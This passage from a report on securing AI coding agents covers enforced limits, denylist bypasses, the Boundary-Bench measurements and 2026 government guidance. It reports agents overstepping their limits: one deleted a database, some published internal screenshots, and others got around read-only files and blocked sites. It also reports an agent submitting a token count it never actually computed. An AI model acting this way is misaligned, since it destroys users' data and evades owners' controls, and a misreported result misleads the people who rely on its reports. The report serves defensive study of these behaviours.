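This advice is hard to reconcile with the tester study if careful review only means answering prompts. The testers had to answer many requests, most of them routine, in an unfamiliar environment. The shop's owner could instead leave routine commands to the classifier and personally approve only changes to the live database, the backups and the permissions. Before deleting backups, the agent could list which ones it would delete, which would remain and who had asked for the deletion. The owner would then have fewer decisions to make and the facts needed to make them,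 although the study didn't test whether people refuse dangerous actions more often under those conditions.

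## Limits enforced by the environment

The shop's owner doesn't have to spot a dangerous deletion if the agent's login can't delete anything. Such a limit works even if the owner never reads the prompt and the agent misunderstands what it is doing.

### Stated, checked and enforced rules

The owner could protect the shop's backups in three ways:

- A *stated rule* is an instruction to the agent, such as "never delete backups". It works only if the model follows it.
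- A *checked rule* has a person or a program inspect each action before it runs. It works only if the inspection recognises the danger.
- An *enforced limit* makes the operation fail. If the agent's login has no permission to delete backups, AWS refuses the deletion however the agent words the command.

Checks often go wrong because many different commands have the same effect. A *denylist* blocks particular commands. If it blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, it may still allow a short Python program that deletes them. Rashidi describes a study called ShellSieve, which collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub and used a language model to look for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

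A restriction is enforced only if the agent can't remove it. In Lim and Neo's tests, models usually got around a read-only file. Any program that runs as the file's owner can make an ordinary read-only file writable again.

### Four common limits

A *network allow-list* names the addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others. A firewall typically forces the agent's traffic through a *proxy*, a go-between program that checks each address against the list. This stops uploads to unlisted servers, but data can still leak through a permitted one. The agents that published internal screenshots put them on GitHub, which a developer's allow-list would normally include.

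With *read-only files*, the operating system blocks changes to the folders that hold the machine's programs and settings but leaves the project folder writable. The agent can usually still read everything, so this limit doesn't keep the password in the shop's `.env` file secret.

An *unprivileged user* is an account without administrator rights. An agent running under one can't install software for the whole machine, change the firewall or make the read-only folders writable. The first two limits therefore depend on this one.

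A *narrow credential* permits only what the task needs, and a *short-lived* one soon expires. Expiry helps if a thief copies the credential or if a permission would otherwise outlast its task. A system called PORTICO, which Rashidi also describes, withdraws an agent's permission as soon as the subtask ends. An agent deleted PocketOS's database within seconds. A credential without permission to delete the database would have prevented this, but expiry would have come too late.

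All of these limits are software, so they can have flaws. At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The contest excluded attacks that required permission checks to be turned off. Rashidi also cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers. A company that runs a strong model therefore has reason to use several limits at once.

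### What limits cost in ordinary work

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much limits interfere with harmless tasks. Their August 2026 benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds limits to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or recovering lost work in git. They tested 12 pairings of a model with agent software, three times per task at each of three levels:

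- With no limits, the agent has administrator rights and open access to the network and files.
- As an ordinary user, it loses the administrator rights but keeps the open access.
- Under all limits, it can contact only a fixed list of 205 domains, apart from its own vendor's service. It can write only to the project folder and a few others, and it has no way to regain administrator rights.

Results for five of the pairings were:

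| Model and agent | Success, no limits | Success, ordinary user | Success, all limits | Rise in cost, all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |

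Across all 12 pairings, the strictest level lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised cost by 16.0% to 167.3%. Most of the lost success came from removing administrator rights, which cut average success from about 74% to 61%. Adding the other limits lowered it to 59%.

Some failures were unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved within the limits. Six required the agent to write to a locked folder, and one needed a file from a website that wasn't on the list of allowed sites. Davidovich and colleagues found that the benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of the other tasks, and they wrote new solutions for the remaining 32. Without the seven impossible tasks, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

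The drop in success was also predictable. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 where the original solution still worked, and that smaller drop could be chance. A company could therefore find out which work a proposed limit will disrupt by running its usual procedures under that limit, without any agent.

Boundary-Bench measures how much the limits hinder agents, not how much protection they provide. Its allow-list includes GitHub's service for sharing text snippets and every address under Amazon's main cloud domain. Even at the strictest level, an agent could read a password and send it to a stranger's storage bucket. The models tested are older than the strongest ones on sale in December 2026, and with three attempts per task, small differences between their results mean little.

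### How agents responded to refusals

Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about the limits. An agent that hit a limit received only an ordinary error: a web request came back as forbidden, a file system was read-only, or an operation was not permitted. At the strictest level, about a third of the attempts with complete records (675 of 2,051) were refused at least once.

Agents often retried destinations that the network limit had blocked. Attempts that ran into the limit recorded 10.5 refusals on average, and about 62% of all network refusals were for a destination already blocked in the same attempt. The models may not have chosen to persist, because package installers retry automatically. Agents didn't repeat operations that failed with file or privilege errors, which look more final.

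Models also built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from its source code or finding substitute data. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna attempted two of the tasks under all limits. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, and the researchers attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds. Success held at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

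Agents rarely gave up on the 82 solvable tasks, where it made sense to keep trying. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and runs that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

On the seven impossible tasks, the right response was to stop and tell the user. Subtracting one published total from another shows that Grok 4.5 cost about $48 on these tasks per full pass through the benchmark, up from about $1.30 without limits. That increase makes up around 60% of its total rise in cost. Claude Fable 5 cost more, about $55, but it had already cost about $28 without limits. The other ten models cost $23 or less.

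One impossible task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset that agents could not download. In 13 attempts, an agent still submitted exactly the right number. In the attempt that Davidovich and colleagues describe, the agent never obtained the data, so it may have remembered the answer from training. A user who saw only the number wouldn't know that the agent hadn't counted the tokens.

The study didn't measure whether agents recognised a refusal as company policy, and their actions don't show whether they did. Websites can also reject requests themselves, and an agent will look for another source whether it thinks a site is broken or knows about the policy and wants to get around it. When the main site for R packages was blocked in one statistics task, the agents tried others until they found the package on a permitted Ubuntu site. That is harmless if the company blocks unfamiliar sites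 in general, but not if it meant to keep that package out. Telling the agent about the limit and the reason for it would take a sentence or two and might prevent wasted effort and unwanted workarounds, although Boundary-Bench didn't test this.

### Whether limits make understanding unnecessary

In the case of the deleted backups, a login that can't delete them protects them whatever the model understands about security and whatever the agent's reason for trying. If the environment refused every harmful operation, it might seem that a company could use any model that writes working code and spend its effort on the limits.

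The argument fails when the environment can't distinguish a harmful operation from a legitimate one. The shop's web server has to read every customer's orders, so its role and database password both allow this. If an agent writes an order page that shows any order to any logged-in customer, the page uses only those permissions. The agent could write it under all of Boundary-Bench's limits without being blocked.

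The owner could move some of the rule into PostgreSQL, the database in the shop's example code, which can restrict which rows a query returns. The web server would then have to pass the customer's identity to the database, and somebody would have to write a rule that also lets support staff see the orders they handle. The database would enforce that rule reliably, but the rule could still be wrong.

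The argument also fails when the agent writes the limits. An agent told to "deploy the shop" decides which machines may reach the database and what the web server's role may do. The environment enforces those settings against anyone who later breaks into the web server, but they are only as good as the agent's understanding of what the shop needs. Every enforcement mechanism in Rashidi's survey assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, 2026) warns that AI agents often recommend insecure configurations because they take the easiest path.

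Chismon, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has suggested that AI could maintain allow-lists, which specify the addresses an application may contact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. This would save tedious work, but an agent that also writes the application could get rid of an error by adding whatever address its code calls. It would be safer for the agent to propose changes to the list and for someone with a separate login to apply them.

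An administrator can limit the permissions an agent may grant. On AWS, such a limit could stop an agent from giving the web server full control of the account. But the limit has to allow every permission that any part of the shop needs, so it wouldn't stop the agent from giving the web server permissions that only the backup job needs. Setting a tighter limit requires knowing what each program does, and limits were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

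### Enforcing security while the model writes

The limits described so far apply when code or commands run. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, February 2026) proposes applying them earlier, so that a model can't produce certain kinds of insecure code.

Livshits starts from the premise that AI is a weak check on AI. The most important bugs often depend on a rare chain of conditions, and a checker with a fixed budget can try only some of the possibilities. If it finds no flaw, it may have missed one. An attacker with a stronger model or more patience can search elsewhere, and next year's models may break code that withstands today's.

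*Formal verification*, which proves that a program meets a written specification, gives a stronger guarantee. However, someone has to confirm that the specification matches what the user wanted and handle the cases the verifier can't decide. One system Livshits discusses, Astrogator, verified 83% of the correct programs in its tests and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, which leaves a substantial number for the developer. Livshits objects that people who vibe code tend to accept every change, which makes them the weakest part of the process.

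The proposed alternative is *constrained decoding*, in which fixed rules restrict what the model may write during generation. This is difficult with ordinary code models because they write a program from beginning to end. If a half-written program hasn't yet removed dangerous characters from a user's text, a later line might still do so, so a rule can't reject it yet. *Diffusion models* work on the whole program at once, so a rule could apply to all of it. As examples, Livshits suggests automatically inserting bounds checks and cleaning any text that goes into a web page.

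Livshits argues for this design but does not test it. The argument rests partly on the fact that most security fixes change only a line or two in one place. This is a good reason to expect the design to work for memory errors and similar flaws, but a weaker one for permission checks, because the right check depends on the project's own rules. In OpenEMR, a constraint that added a permission check to every page could have added the wrong one.

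The objection to relying on people has the same limit. The low refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers supports Livshits's doubts about routine approval. But automation cannot determine whether the shop's support staff should see customers' orders if the owner has never decided, so a more realistic aim for access control is to ask people fewer and clearer questions.

### What government agencies advise

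Official guidance from 2026 favours enforced limits, though most of it covers AI agents in general, not coding agents specifically. The most detailed is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote with the UK's NCSC, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, permissions for only the exact resources and operations the task needs, and no write access to logs. They also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies want approval for actions where an error could do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion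 of critical records. Approving every outgoing connection would take up much of a person's attention, so an allow-list for routine traffic seems better.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out deploying a shop that holds customer records. But the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns that in practice many developers let coding agents run with automatic approval and the developer's full permissions.

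The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice tells organisations to write clear instructions but not to "rely on prompting alone". They should block network access by default, permit only necessary connections, and give each agent its own identity so that logs distinguish its actions from a person's. A proxy can add credentials to requests without showing them to the agent, as in the vault design that Kenney and colleagues tested. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model running locally. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network connection as well as stopping the program. Infosecurity Magazine's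 *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

NIST's work is less complete. Davidovich and colleagues derived their strictest level from its SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency plans to adapt the catalogue to several kinds of AI, including single agents, a category that DHInsights says covers coding assistants. By late October 2026, the project page offered an outline only for predictive AI, such as systems that score credit applications. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in the same month NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents. NIST has also begun a series of articles on how agents should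 identify themselves and obtain authorisation, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### Matching mistakes to checks

No single check or limit covers every mistake an agent might make with the shop, and each leaves a different decision to a person:

| Mistake | Check or limit that can catch it | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed secret: the database password is in the code or in a saved command | A secret scan before each commit, or a vault that keeps the password from the agent | Replace any leaked password, and look for secrets in forms that scanners miss, such as screenshots |
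| Open path: strangers can reach the database through the maintenance machine | A program that searches all the network rules together, followed by connection attempts from outside | Decide which paths the shop needs, including the one for the nightly backup |
| Excess permission: the web server's role can delete backups | A solver that compares the policy with an approved target, and a ceiling on what the agent may grant | Approve the target, and set the ceiling |
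| Missing check: any customer can open any order | An exploit test that logs in as one customer and requests another's order | Decide who may see an order, including support staff |
| Overeager action: the agent deletes the backups to free up space | A login that can't delete them, with an action classifier for actions the login permits | State what the task covers, and approve any exception |
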